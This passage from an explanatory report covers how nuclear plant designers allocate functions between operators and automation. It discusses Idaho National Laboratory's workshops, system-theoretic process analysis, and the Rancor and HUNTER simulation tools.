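Most of this guidance suits a team that is starting from nothing, whereas an operating plant already has an allocation. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory for nuclear research, have been working out how such plants can change it. Kovesdi found that the guidance had four weaknesses for this purpose:

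- It assumes a new design, while an existing plant usually buys a commercial control system that it can set up in only a few ways.
- It concentrates on safety and has little to offer on producing electricity, although plants now want automation partly to reduce their running costs.
- It comes with few published examples of real use.
- It deals with what one operator perceives and does, and neglects how automation changes the way a crew works together.

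The 1983 procedure has influenced the industry. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* lists it as a reference, and a 2015 guide from the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies, sets out a 17-step method that follows it closely. But a reference in a licensing document doesn't show whether the designers worked through every question or only cited the procedure afterwards.

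In practice, designers often seem to start from the allocation in an existing design. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* gives a technical justification for each difference in automation, so the functions that stay the same need less explanation. This is efficient, and NUREG-0711 accepts operating experience as one basis for allocation. But a poor allocation can survive for decades if nobody has a reason to question it.

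In 2022, Kovesdi and colleagues tried out a method for allocating functions at existing plants, with help from the operations team at Constellation Energy. The plant was replacing safety-related controls with a digital system, the first upgrade of its kind, and some levels of automation would change. In the method's four steps, the team analyses the functions, chooses scenarios, allocates the functions, and documents the result. How thoroughly the team does this depends on the size of the upgrade and on how the plant allocated the functions before.

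The Idaho workshop differs from the 1983 panel mainly in its use of scenarios, since the panel had nothing to try out. Some of the questions after each scenario followed the steps of a decision, from noticing a problem to acting on it. A team can use the workshop to find where operators struggle, but the method doesn't convert those difficulties into an allocation, so it is still structured expert judgement. A second workshop examined the tasks left to people, including whether a short operator could reach the controls.

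Kovesdi also recommends newer techniques, including system-theoretic process analysis, in which a team maps who controls what, and with what feedback, then looks for control actions that could be unsafe. For the tube rupture, the team might list "close the isolation valve on the intact generator" as an unsafe action, ask what could lead an operator or the software to take it, and redesign the display or the allocation accordingly. The technique could reveal a hazard that a list of abilities would miss, although someone still has to choose how to remove it.

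The laboratory's more recent work focuses more on simulation. Its researchers have built Rancor, a simplified control room that can run at different levels of automation, and HUNTER, a virtual operator that quickly produces large amounts of simulated performance data. Their 2024 report describes both. A team could use such tools to compare many allocations cheaply and test only the best few with licensed crews.

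*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* explains why studies on simplified simulators can use students as well as operators. The researchers kept to tasks that depend on practised skills or written rules, such as closing valves in a fixed order, which both groups perform in much the same way. Identifying the ruptured generator when the readings conflict takes more than practised skills or written rules, so simplified simulators are least useful for the part of the job that designers find hardest to allocate.

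*Function Allocation: Myths, Process, and Emerging Methods* (2025), a conference paper from the laboratory, reports the first results of a literature review. The review searched for methods that do more for designers than describe what people and automation will do. The NRC staff's larger count suggests that such methods exist but descriptive ones are still more common.
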